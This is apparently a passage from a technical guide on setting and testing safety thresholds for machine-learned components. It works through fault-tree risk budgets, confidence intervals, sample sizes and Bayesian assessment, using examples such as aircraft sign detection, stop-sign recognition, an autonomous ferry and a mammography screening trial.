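| Share of failures with a common cause | Rate at which both models fail | Harmed patients a year |
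|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 11 |
| All | 0.01 | 100 |

A common cause behind 1% of each model's failures uses up the whole tolerance. Testing each model separately can't detect it, because each model scores 99% in every row. The developer has to run both models on the same prescriptions and count how often they fail together. If the models fail independently, about ten joint failures are expected in 100,000 prescriptions. A count near 108 would suggest that a common cause is behind 10% of each model's failures (the 10% row).

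The assurance case should then treat the common cause as a separate failure. "Both models fail" becomes an OR gate over two events, one in which a single cause defeats both models and one in which they fail independently. The independent failures already use 0.0001 of the budget, which leaves 0.0001 for the common cause.

### Pai's braking example

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works down from an aviation safety limit to a limit for a neural network. The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the scene ahead, and the network detects the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the pilots. It can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

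Aviation engineers normally put only hardware failures into a numerical fault tree. Software, including a trained network, doesn't fail at random, because the same input always produces the same output. But the images that reach the network vary unpredictably, and it will get some share of them wrong. Pai treats that share, weighted by how often each kind of image occurs, as the network's probability of failure. Kläs, Dong and their respective colleagues reason similarly. The resulting number is valid only for that mix of images, so an airport with more fog may need a new estimate.

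The limits run as follows:

| Level | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction of the alert | 10^-3 per flight hour | Aviation's limit for a "minor" failure |
| Missed sign, learned component | 4 × 10^-4 per flight | Share from an earlier fault tree for the system |
| Missed sign, adjusted | 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation | Half of that share, assuming two signs per flight |
| Missed sign in a single image | 0.1 | Binomial calculation |

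The failure is "minor" only because the pilots are already watching for signs and the alert is an extra layer of protection. If the aircraft relied on the system alone, the top-level limit and every limit below it would be much stricter. Pai states the adjusted figure per taxi operation, although dividing by two signs effectively makes it a limit per sign.

To decide whether a sign is there, the system looks at 12 images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai assumes that every image has the same miss probability, p, and that the images are independent. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly k misses is

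C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the terms are:

- 7 misses: 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5 = 4.68 × 10^-5
- 8 misses: 495 × 0.1^8 × 0.9^4 = 0.32 × 10^-5
- 9 to 12 misses: 0.02 × 10^-5 in total

The sum is 5.0 × 10^-5, a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10^-4. The sum reaches 2.0 × 10^-4 at p = 0.124, so 0.124 is the highest miss rate that meets the target. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

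The confirmation rule matters as much as the network. The network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the target if the rule required five detections, but only about 8% if it required seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes the system more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai's analysis leaves out these false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic as a result.

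One of Pai's other requirements doesn't follow from the target. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio" in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. Three or more misses would exceed this limit, and a network that exactly met the 0.1 requirement would have that many in about 11% of sets. The confirmation rule allows six misses.

The margin between 0.1 and 0.124 also determines the sample size. Pai wants the measured miss rate to lie within 0.012 of the true one, which is half the margin, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, gives the number of samples needed:

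ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393, rounded up

A network that missed exactly 10% in such a test would very probably have a true miss rate below 11.2%, which is under the limit of 12.4%. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods could justify a smaller sample. The sample size also depends heavily on the tolerance. Halving it to 0.006 would require about 105,600 samples.

These samples must be independent. If the 12 images from one approach to a sign are so alike that together they give the tester little more information than a single image, the developer would need nearly 26,393 separate approaches. Collecting 26,393 frames from a few hours of video would not be enough.

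### If the images are not independent

Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a detection distance of up to 85 metres. On those figures, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the 12 images. Low sun that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the others.

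In the extreme case, the network either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. The network still misses 10% of images and meets its requirement, but the system now misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target failure rate.

Much weaker dependence is enough to push the failure rate above the target. Suppose one sign in 100 stands in poor light, where the network misses it in 60% of images. Elsewhere, the network misses signs in slightly under 10% of images, so the average is still 10%. In poor light, the system fails to confirm about two signs in three. Its overall failure rate is about 0.0067, or 33 times the target.

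Pai concedes that successive images are correlated, which violates the independence that the binomial calculation assumes, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements. Engineers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated data and may not use the binomial formula to do so. Pai also argues that random failure lies between a perfect network and one that is always wrong, so requirements that assume random failure meet the target "by construction" and describe the worst tolerable case.

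The distinction between setting a requirement and verifying it is sound. A limit of 0.1 per image gives the network's developers something to aim for before the rest of the system exists. How engineers arrived at 0.1 no longer matters if they later test whole approaches to signs and find that the system fails to confirm fewer than 2 signs in 10,000.

The "by construction" argument is weaker, because a network whose failures on the 12 images occur together can satisfy the limit of 0.1 per image but miss the target by a factor of 500. The per-image requirement therefore allows worse cases than random failure. An assurance case that tested only the per-image node and calculated the rest would pass this network, so the parent claim, that the system confirms signs, needs its own test on real image sequences.

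Another node can limit the dependence directly. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests that requirements for a learned component may restrict how its errors are distributed as well as how many there are. They could set a maximum number of errors in a row, or require similar error rates across different kinds of input. For the aircraft, a limit on the miss rate in low sun would expose the problem that the average hides.

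### From hazard analysis to a fault tree

Pai began with a fault tree that other engineers had drawn. Dong and colleagues describe how to build one for a new system, using the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They start with the properties that owners, operators and regulators want, such as keeping a safe distance from the equipment. They then do a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team of experts applies guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to each flow of data through the system.

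For the flow from object detection to obstacle avoidance, "wrong value" leads to a misclassified object. The team records possible consequences, such as erratic navigation and a collision, and possible safeguards, such as a minimum reliability for the classifier. A safeguard may introduce new properties that the vehicle must satisfy, so the team repeats the study.

HAZOP results don't convert easily into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore first write out each hazard as a chain of events, for example from a misclassified object through the navigation system to a vehicle coming too close to a pipeline. The chains become the branches of the tree, and the engineers add the gates where branches meet.

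Engineers can then calculate upwards from component failures to the top event, or downwards from a tolerable risk to each component. Usually, many combinations of component targets meet the same tolerance. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different values and checking which ones affect the top event most, until the team finds the most practical combination. If the classifier can't meet its target, the team may retrain it, or improve another component and divide the risk again.

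This is a good way to find which nodes a tree needs, but Dong and colleagues' published tree for the vehicle has no probabilities. They suggest human divers or remote operators as the benchmark for the top event and acknowledge that data on how well these people perform may be lacking. The example therefore shows how to construct the tree, but not that the numbers at the bottom are achievable.

### Out-of-scope use and flawed test data

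A component's share of the budget has to cover more than the errors that appear in a test. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that recognises stop signs on German public roads. When a stop sign is present, the probability that the component misses it without a warning may be at most 0.002. At the 99.99% confidence they require, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test of 100,000 images.

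That limit is correct if nobody uses the component outside its intended scope and every label in the test data is right. Kläs and colleagues replace both assumptions with numbers. Their formula, with simpler symbols, is

unsafe rate ≤ T × (1 − S − W) + S × (1 − D)

T is the upper bound on the network's failure rate within its scope. S is the share of use that falls outside the scope, where the network is assumed to always fail. W is the share of in-scope failures that the component detects and reports, so that the vehicle can slow down or hand over to the driver. D is the share of out-of-scope use that the component detects.

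In their example, 0.05% of use falls outside the scope because drivers cross into France or signs get a new design. This lowers the permitted T from 0.002 to 0.0015. A runtime check that caught 85 of 200 failures in a test would support a W of only 0.30 at the required confidence, which still raises T to 0.0021. Half of the out-of-scope use is abroad, and a location check that catches 99% of it raises T further, to 0.0025.

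Wrong labels always reduce the limit. If a stop sign is mislabelled, a network that misses it appears to be right. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a real failure, so they subtract the rate of wrong labels, 0.1% in the example, from the failure rate allowed in the test.

| What the argument includes | Permitted failure rate, perfect labels | Permitted failure rate, 0.1% wrong labels |
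|---|---|---|
| In-scope failures only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| And out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| And warnings about likely failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| And the location check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

If the only adjustment is for wrong labels, the network is allowed to miss fewer than 64 signs in the test instead of 149. In the second row, wrong labels use half of the whole budget and out-of-scope use takes a quarter. Halving the rate of wrong labels would double the failure rate allowed in the test, and might cost less than improving the network. If out-of-scope use reached 0.2%, it would use the whole budget, and even a perfect network would fail unless such use could be detected.

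Some of these inputs come from experts rather than statistics. Out-of-scope use, for instance, depends on where people will drive and how signs will change, so Kläs and colleagues combine vehicle records with deliberately pessimistic estimates. They also let the estimate rise over time, so the same test result may support the claim this year but not in five years.

Kläs and colleagues recommend using software that compares new images with the test images and flags those that look unfamiliar, but without giving it a number in the argument. Nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so nobody can say what share the software would catch. A location check can be given a number because its effect can be estimated from data. In any fault tree, it is sensible to keep an unmeasured safeguard but not to loosen another node's threshold because of it.

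### Contracts between components

When different companies build the parts of a system, no one company may know enough to draw the whole tree. Contract-based design, a method from software engineering, gives each component a contract that states a guarantee and the assumptions under which it holds. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, turn these contracts into separate modules of an assurance case.

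Their later paper, *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025), applies the idea to an autonomous ferry that must keep a safe distance from obstacles. Simplified, the contracts include these:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the expected properties and behaviour | Predicted positions and sizes of obstacles |
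| Motion planning | It receives that data, a valid route and a safe minimum distance | A next position that keeps the ferry safe |
| Positioning | It receives the next position | The ferry moves there |

Each contract becomes a claim that its guarantee holds if its assumptions do. Each link between components becomes a claim that one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. Engineers can then assess each claim separately. If a supplier replaces a component, engineers need to reassess only that component and its links.

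McGeorge and Glomsrud turned to contracts after trying to build a single assurance case for the ferry's navigation. The single case needed too many nodes with too many dependencies, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to share all their details with each other. Contracts let the team concentrate on the new autonomous functions. The positioning system was complex but already had a good record, so they relied on its contract without breaking the system down into its parts.

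Numbers make a mismatch easy to see. Suppose the motion planner is designed on the assumption that it will receive data on 99.99% of obstacles at 100 metres, but the supplier of the situational awareness component guarantees only 99.9%. The link fails even if both companies meet their own contracts. McGeorge and Glomsrud suggest either improving the component or relaxing the assumption, which would probably mean changing the system elsewhere. For example, the ferry could travel more slowly, so that it needs to detect obstacles only at 60 metres. If the component reaches 99.99% at that distance, the link passes.

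Burton shows how to turn a contract for a learned component into a threshold. The strict contract requires the output to satisfy the guarantee for every input that meets the assumptions, but nobody can prove this for a network that processes camera images. Burton therefore requires the guarantee to hold for a minimum share of those inputs, weighted by how often they occur.

The threshold doesn't cover inputs that violate the assumptions, so a supplier can improve the score by narrowing the assumptions. Suppose a component succeeds in 99.98% of cases when its assumptions hold, but they don't hold in one use in 1,000. If the component always fails in those uses, its total failure rate is 0.0012, six times its failure rate of 0.0002 when the assumptions hold. Each assumption therefore needs its own threshold and an owner, who may be an operator rather than a supplier. In the ferry example, the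 company that deploys the ferry has to guarantee the valid route and the safe distance.

Contracts record what each part must deliver, but they don't determine how to divide a risk among the parts. McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend using a model of the system to calculate how uncertainty in the components affects the whole, then citing the result as evidence in the argument. A fault tree can serve as that model. Combining measured guarantees across several learned components is harder. Herd and colleagues express their estimates for each driving situation as contracts, but they tested only single components and left combining the guarantees for future work.

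### Thresholds set by judgement

Sometimes there is no failure model to calculate from. The staff assistant may give a wrong answer because a policy document is out of date, because the search finds the wrong document, or because the language model adds something that the document doesn't contain. If the company's 2% tolerance covers all three causes, the company has to divide it among them, but before launch it has no data on how many errors each will produce. It might allow 0.5% for outdated documents, 0.5% for the search and 1% for the model.

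A poor guess does little damage here because the company can test the parent directly. It can check a sample of final answers against the 98% threshold, and that result decides whether the parent passes. The three smaller limits mainly help locate a problem, and the company can move budget between them once it sees where the errors occur.

Developers must rely more on expert judgement when nobody can test the parent before release, as with a harm that should occur only twice a year. The experts should then give a range for each uncertain input to show how much it affects the threshold. If they think that between 0.1% and 5% of wrong prescriptions harm a patient, the formula gives thresholds from 99.8% to 99.996%, a 50-fold difference in the permitted failure rate. Kläs and colleagues prefer pessimistic estimates, so the developer should start with 99.996%. Narrowing the range, for example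 by examining what happened after past dispensing errors, may be cheaper than building a system that meets the strictest threshold.

Another option is to use a published scheme, such as safety integrity levels, that prescribes how rigorous development must be for each level of risk. McGeorge and Glomsrud reject such schemes for new technology because the schemes rest on past experience, which may no longer apply. They also reject subjective probabilities for the strength of an argument, since there is no objective way to assign them, and want reviewers to judge the argument and its evidence directly. This avoids false precision but gives a supplier no target to design for. A judged threshold is still useful as a target if the assurance case labels it as a judgement and records who made it, why, and how many harms it would permit.

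Some claims should have a written condition instead of a percentage. "The hazard list is 95% complete" means little, because nobody knows how many hazards are missing. The condition could instead be that two teams have searched for hazards separately and the developer has dealt with everything either team found. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 permits developers to evaluate every risk qualitatively.

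Thresholds set by judgment must still add up to no more than the total budget. If a manager relaxes the assistant's search limit from 0.5% to 1% because the search team is struggling, and changes nothing else, the three limits add up to 2.5%, which exceeds the 2% allowed by the parent's 98% threshold. Every child could then pass while the parent failed.

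## Testing whether a measured node meets its threshold

Two honest testers could apply the threshold "at least 98% of answers free of invention" to the same assistant and reach opposite verdicts, for example because one used questions that staff had asked and the other used questions that the developers had written. To prevent this, whoever writes the assurance case has to settle seven points before anyone sees a result.

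| Point to settle | For the staff assistant |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of answers with no invented content, judged by two reviewers against the policy documents |
| Direction | At least 98%, with the burden of proof on the developer |
| Population of cases | A random sample of the questions staff ask |
| Subgroups | At least 96% for pay, leave and safety questions separately |
| Time window | One calendar month, with the version that the company will release |
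| Statistical confidence | 95% |
| Missing data | An answer that nobody can grade counts as a failure |

The choice of measure matters because a system can do well on one kind of error by doing badly on another. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program* evaluated an AI system that judged from endoscope images whether early stomach cancers had spread below the inner lining. The main threshold was recognising at least 75% of the shallow cancers. The system passed, recognising 124 of 136 (91.2%), but it also labelled 23 of 68 deeper cancers as shallow. A program that called every cancer shallow would have scored 100%. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* examined AI that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The target for working without a doctor was 80% on both sensitivity, the share of real hazards the AI detects, and specificity, the share of harmless messages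 it correctly leaves alone.

The direction of the test includes who has the burden of proof. "At least 98%" could mean that the developer must show the rate is above 98%, or that a critic must show it is below. When there is too little data to show either, the node fails if the burden was on the developer and passes if it was on the critic. In an assurance case, the developer has the burden because the developer is making the claim.

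Missing data can also change whether a node meets its threshold. Suppose reviewers sample 1,000 answers, 30 of the logs are unreadable, and 10 of the other answers contain invented information. The score is 99.0% if the reviewers ignore the missing answers and 96.0% if they count them as failures. Ignoring them is safe only if the logs went missing for reasons unrelated to quality. If the assistant tends to crash in the middle of bad answers, the missing ones may be the worst.

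### Why the average is not enough

A component that succeeds in 7 of 10 trials has an observed success rate of 0.70, which is below a threshold of 0.80, but its true rate could be on either side of the threshold. A component with a true rate of 0.90 would succeed 7 times or fewer in about 7% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 0.50 would succeed 7 times or more in about 17%.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For the exact 95% interval, the lower end is the rate at which 7 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which 7 or fewer would. Here the interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. This range includes the threshold of 0.80, so the test doesn't show whether the component meets it.

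Ten trials were too few to show with 95% confidence that the component's true success rate is above 0.80. A component whose true rate is exactly 0.80 succeeds in all 10 trials about 11% of the time, and 95% confidence requires that chance to be at most 5%. The smallest test that can meet this requirement is 14 trials, all of which must succeed.

The staff assistant's 975 good answers in 1,000 have the same problem on a smaller scale. The interval runs from 96.3% to 98.4%, so the true rate could still be above 98%. To show with 95% confidence that it is, the assistant could give at most 12 bad answers in the sample, a score of 98.8%. Kläs and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment in their stop-sign test when they allow fewer than 149 misses instead of 200.

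It is useful to record one of three results for each node. A node passes if the data show that it meets the threshold, fails if they show that it doesn't, and is otherwise inconclusive. An inconclusive result does not count as a pass, but the developer may need more data rather than a better system.

### False passes and false failures

Suppose a pedestrian detector must have a miss rate below 10%, and its developer tests it on 100 independent images. If the true miss rate were exactly 10%, the chance of four or fewer misses would be 2.4%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 5.8%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the detector meets the threshold only if it misses at most four times. If the developer just compared the observed miss rate with the limit, ten misses would be allowed, and a detector with a true miss rate of 12% would pass about one time in three.

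Good detectors would often fail under the stricter rule. A detector with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, would fail 56% of such tests by missing five or more images.

| Images | Most misses allowed | Chance that a detector at the 10% limit passes | Chance that a detector with a 5% miss rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 56% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.2% | 20% |
| 300 | 21 | 4.6% | 5% |

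A false pass endangers the pedestrians, while the burden of a false failure falls mainly on the developer, who has to pay for another test and a delay. A false failure can also hurt the public if the rejected system was safer than the one in use. Since the developer gains from a lenient test, someone else should set the permitted chance of a false pass. The developer can then choose the sample size, weighing the price of more images against the risk that a good product fails.

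Improving the detector is an alternative to collecting more images. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would pass the 100-image test about 95% of the time, as often as one with a 5% miss rate passes the 300-image test. Pai needed 26,393 samples for the taxiing aircraft because the margin was narrow.

### A breast-screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system decided whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

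The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) defines as cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a negative screen. The protocol set a "non-inferiority margin" of 20%, meaning the AI group's rate could be up to a fifth higher than the control group's. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

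The AI passed because the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is below the limit of 1.20. The same data would have failed with a margin of 15%, which is why the investigators had to choose the margin before seeing the results. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes ratios above 1. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

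Setting a margin of 20% means deciding how much harm is tolerable. At the control group's rate, it would permit 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 350 per million. Whoever sets such a margin should be able to defend that number to the women concerned, for instance by pointing to the radiologists' time freed for other patients.

In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, a target counted as met if the measured value alone exceeded it. IDx-DR detects eye disease caused by diabetes and was the first autonomous AI diagnostic device that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* reports that the trial's targets were more than 85% for sensitivity and more than 82.5% for specificity. Measured specificity was 90.7%, and its whole interval (88.3% to 92.7%) was above the target. Measured sensitivity was 87.2%, but its interval ran from 81.8%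 to 91.2%, so the data did not rule out a true sensitivity below 85%.

### Failures too rare to count

The prescription system may fail in at most 2 of every 10,000 uses. If its true failure rate were exactly at that limit, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be

(1 − 0.0002)^n

If the failure rate equals the limit, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% at n = 14,978, so the developer needs about 15,000 trials without a failure to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the limit gives approximately the same number. If the plan allows one failure, the developer needs about 23,700 trials.

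A test that permits no failures rejects many systems that meet their threshold. A system that failed at half the permitted rate would have only a 22% chance of passing a test of 15,000 trials. To have a 95% chance, a system would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the permitted rate.

Testing cannot realistically show that a system meets the strictest limits, so such claims need other grounds for confidence. Aviation's limit of 10^-9 per flight hour would require 3 billion hours without the failure, but the fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies only 60 million hours in its whole life.

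### Many nodes and many looks

Suppose all 20 nodes in a tree meet their thresholds, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing its node. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false failure is 64%.

Larger tests are a better way to reduce false failures than looser pass marks, which would put the public at greater risk. If all 20 nodes had the pedestrian detector's limit and a true miss rate of 5%, testing each on 550 images instead of 300 would bring the chance of any false failure below 5%.

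False passes don't multiply in the same way if the parent needs every child to pass, because an unsafe child still has only a 5% chance of passing, however many siblings it has. The risk does grow when a developer can choose among attempts. A company that tests 20 unsafe versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of finding one that passes. The assurance case should therefore report every attempt, including the failed ones.

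Checking the data repeatedly is a less obvious way of making several attempts. Suppose a tester will accept the pedestrian detector if it has no misses after 29 images, at most one after 50, or at most four after 100. Each rule gives 95% confidence by itself. But a tester who checks at all three points and stops at the first pass will accept a detector with a miss rate at the 10% limit 7.6% of the time. To keep this chance within 5%, the tester can allow about 1.7% for each check. This works for the same reason that shares of a risk budget add up safely under an OR gate.

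*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists three analyses that the MASAI trial's investigators planned in the protocol. The interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference just missed statistical significance, and the investigators reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

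Checks continue after release, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. A system that meets its threshold but faces a monthly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The operator could require two bad months in a row before acting, but would then take longer to notice a real decline. Another option is to use confidence intervals that stay valid however often someone checks, though they are wider at any single check.

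### Using evidence from before the test

In a classical test, "95% confidence" means that a system at or beyond the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good. If only one in 100 candidates is good, and the good one always passes, about five bad ones may pass too, and then only about one in six of the systems that passed would be good.

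Bayesian assessment tries to estimate what people usually want to know, the probability that the system is good. The assessor starts with a probability based on the system's design and earlier tests, then updates it with the new results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality.

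Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only how likely the car is to meet its engineering goal, such as a failure rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, rather than asking for a probability for every possible failure rate. They then assume the least favourable beliefs that fit this answer. If the assessor is 90% sure, the worst case is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is only just worse than human drivers.

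These are odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The fatality-free miles must therefore be 19/9, or 2.1, times as likely for the good car as for the bad one, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts from odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171. The same calculation works for the prescription system, with a goal of 2 failures in a million:

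| Starting belief that the system meets the goal | Fatality-free miles | Failure-free prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None used (classical method) | 275 million | 15,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 3,800 |
| 10% | 476 million | 26,000 |

The Bayesian test needs fewer prescriptions only because of the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a high starting belief might be justified for a simple safety subsystem, which engineers can verify by conventional means. But if 90% is too optimistic, 3,800 prescriptions are too few. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who reject subjective probabilities in assurance arguments, would presumably not accept the 90% figure. It is best to state the starting belief as a separate claim with its own evidence, and to report the classical sample size beside the Bayesian one.

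A starting belief that looks neutral can also be a strong assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, examined the common choice of treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this assumption, an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. When Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that the assumption gives to three broad ranges, and took the worst case within each, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the ranges. Most of the apparent confidence had come from the detailed shape of the starting belief, which nobody had justified.

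Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that after a developer fixes the fault behind a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. With the "neutral" starting belief, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 9,229.

Even a worst-case calculation can be too optimistic if the log omits an important detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of failure. In one of their examples, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring the assessor's confidence then takes about 10 billion further correct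 decisions if the log records only that a failure occurred, but about 10 trillion in the worst case if it also records which kind.

A sceptic may believe a good monitor would almost never make a particular kind of mistake, so even one counts heavily against it. If the assessor can't set a minimum rate for each kind of mistake, no amount of further success is enough. Popov, another critic, found something similar for driving conditions. Worst-case results that ignored a vehicle's different operating modes were sometimes more optimistic than those from a Bayesian model that included them. If the log doesn't record the kind of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of kinds and using the lowest. That is sound advice, but recording the kind of failure from the start would take less work.

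### Cases that are related or unlike real use

All the sample sizes so far assume independent cases. Suppose 100 pedestrian images come from 20 video clips, with five images from each, and the correlation between the results within a clip is 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of images by

1 + (images per clip − 1) × correlation

which is 3 here. The 100 images are worth about 33, and a test of 33 independent images can show a miss rate below 10% only if there are no misses at all.

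A long record of success can be misleading if the outcomes are correlated. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt that outcomes are independent. At first, each failure-free decision increased the assessor's worst-case confidence, but eventually that confidence began to fall, and with enough successes it approached zero. A very long run without failures may mean that failures are rare, but it may also mean that conditions stayed easy, and we can't tell which from more successes under the same conditions.

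The test cases must also resemble real use. Suppose a system fails in 8% of foggy cases and 1% of clear ones. If half the test images are foggy, it will fail on about 4.5% of them. On a route where only 5% of the driving is in fog, it would fail 1.35% of the time. With a limit of 2%, the system fails the test but is good enough for the route. A test with too little fog could pass a system that fails too often on the route.

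Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to find as many faults as possible from testing to estimate reliability. A tester looking for faults should choose hard cases, but the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate in use. To estimate reliability, the tester needs cases in the proportions in which users will meet them. Burton points out that nobody can know those proportions perfectly for something as complex as driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. Kläs and colleagues add that the developers must not have used the test data to train or tune the system.

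Evidence that a car meets its safety threshold in one place can count for much less in another. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, just enough to support a 90% belief that it is as safe as a human driver there. The company now wants to run it in a second city. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million fatality-free miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the first city required. The car needs more miles because the 90% belief applied only to the first city. A software update raises the same problem.

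### Estimating each situation separately with CUBICS

When performance depends heavily on conditions, a tester can estimate it for each set of conditions. CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, does this with a simple Bayesian calculation. The engineers choose conditions that matter, such as weather and time of day, and treat each combination as a situation. For each situation they count successes and failures and add two imaginary cases, normally one of each:

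estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The earlier estimate of 25% for fog at dawn or dusk is 6/24. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2 / (cases + 2), which is 8.3% in the fog and 0.05% in clear daylight. If the only case for a foggy night is a missed truck, the raw success rate is 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 67%, because one case is too few to know the success rate.

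When it is uncertain which situation the vehicle is in, CUBICS splits the evidence between the possible situations according to their probabilities. If there is an 80% probability that a failure happened in rain and a 20% probability that it happened in dry conditions, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry count. CUBICS then weights each situation by how often it occurs to produce an overall estimate.

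Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true values, though uncertainty remained wide for the rare situations. These results confirm that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, because the simulation satisfied all of them.

They then applied the method to the object detector they had trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. The overall success rate for detecting people was the same whether they pooled all the cases or combined the results from each situation. But the combined estimate had about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for limited data in some situations and for not knowing exactly how often each one occurs.

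Another experiment mislabelled some clear-daylight results as coming from other situations, as a faulty weather sensor might. The estimates for those situations rose, most of all in fog, where there was little real data to dilute the error. Testing a threshold for a rare situation therefore also depends on the component that recognises the situation.

CUBICS estimates performance but doesn't by itself decide whether a node passes. Exact 95% intervals for the published counts give these results against a threshold of 60%:

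| Situation | People found | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% to 66% | Pass |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 64% to 66% | Pass |
| Rainy, night | 218 of 375 | 53% to 63% | Inconclusive |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 8% to 45% | Fail |

On rainy nights the average of 58% is below the threshold, but the true rate could still be above it. More images might show whether it is. Herd and colleagues see the small number of fog cases as a reason to restrict use or collect more data, but 22 people are enough to test this threshold. A detector that found 60% of people would find five or fewer of 22 in only about one in 2,300 tests. The evidence is weaker if many of the 22 appeared in the same few images.

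Herd and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method treats every miss alike, although missing a pedestrian nearby is worse than missing one far away. Failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. Old results also keep their full weight, so the estimates can lag when a detector's performance declines.

The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations, and showing a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 in every one would take about 120,000 failure-free cases. Ten such conditions make 1,024 situations and would take about 15 million cases. Herd and colleagues suggest models that group related situations. Developers who pool evidence within a group would need fewer cases, but they would have to justify the claim that the situations are alike.

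## Setting thresholds for confidence where performance cannot be measured

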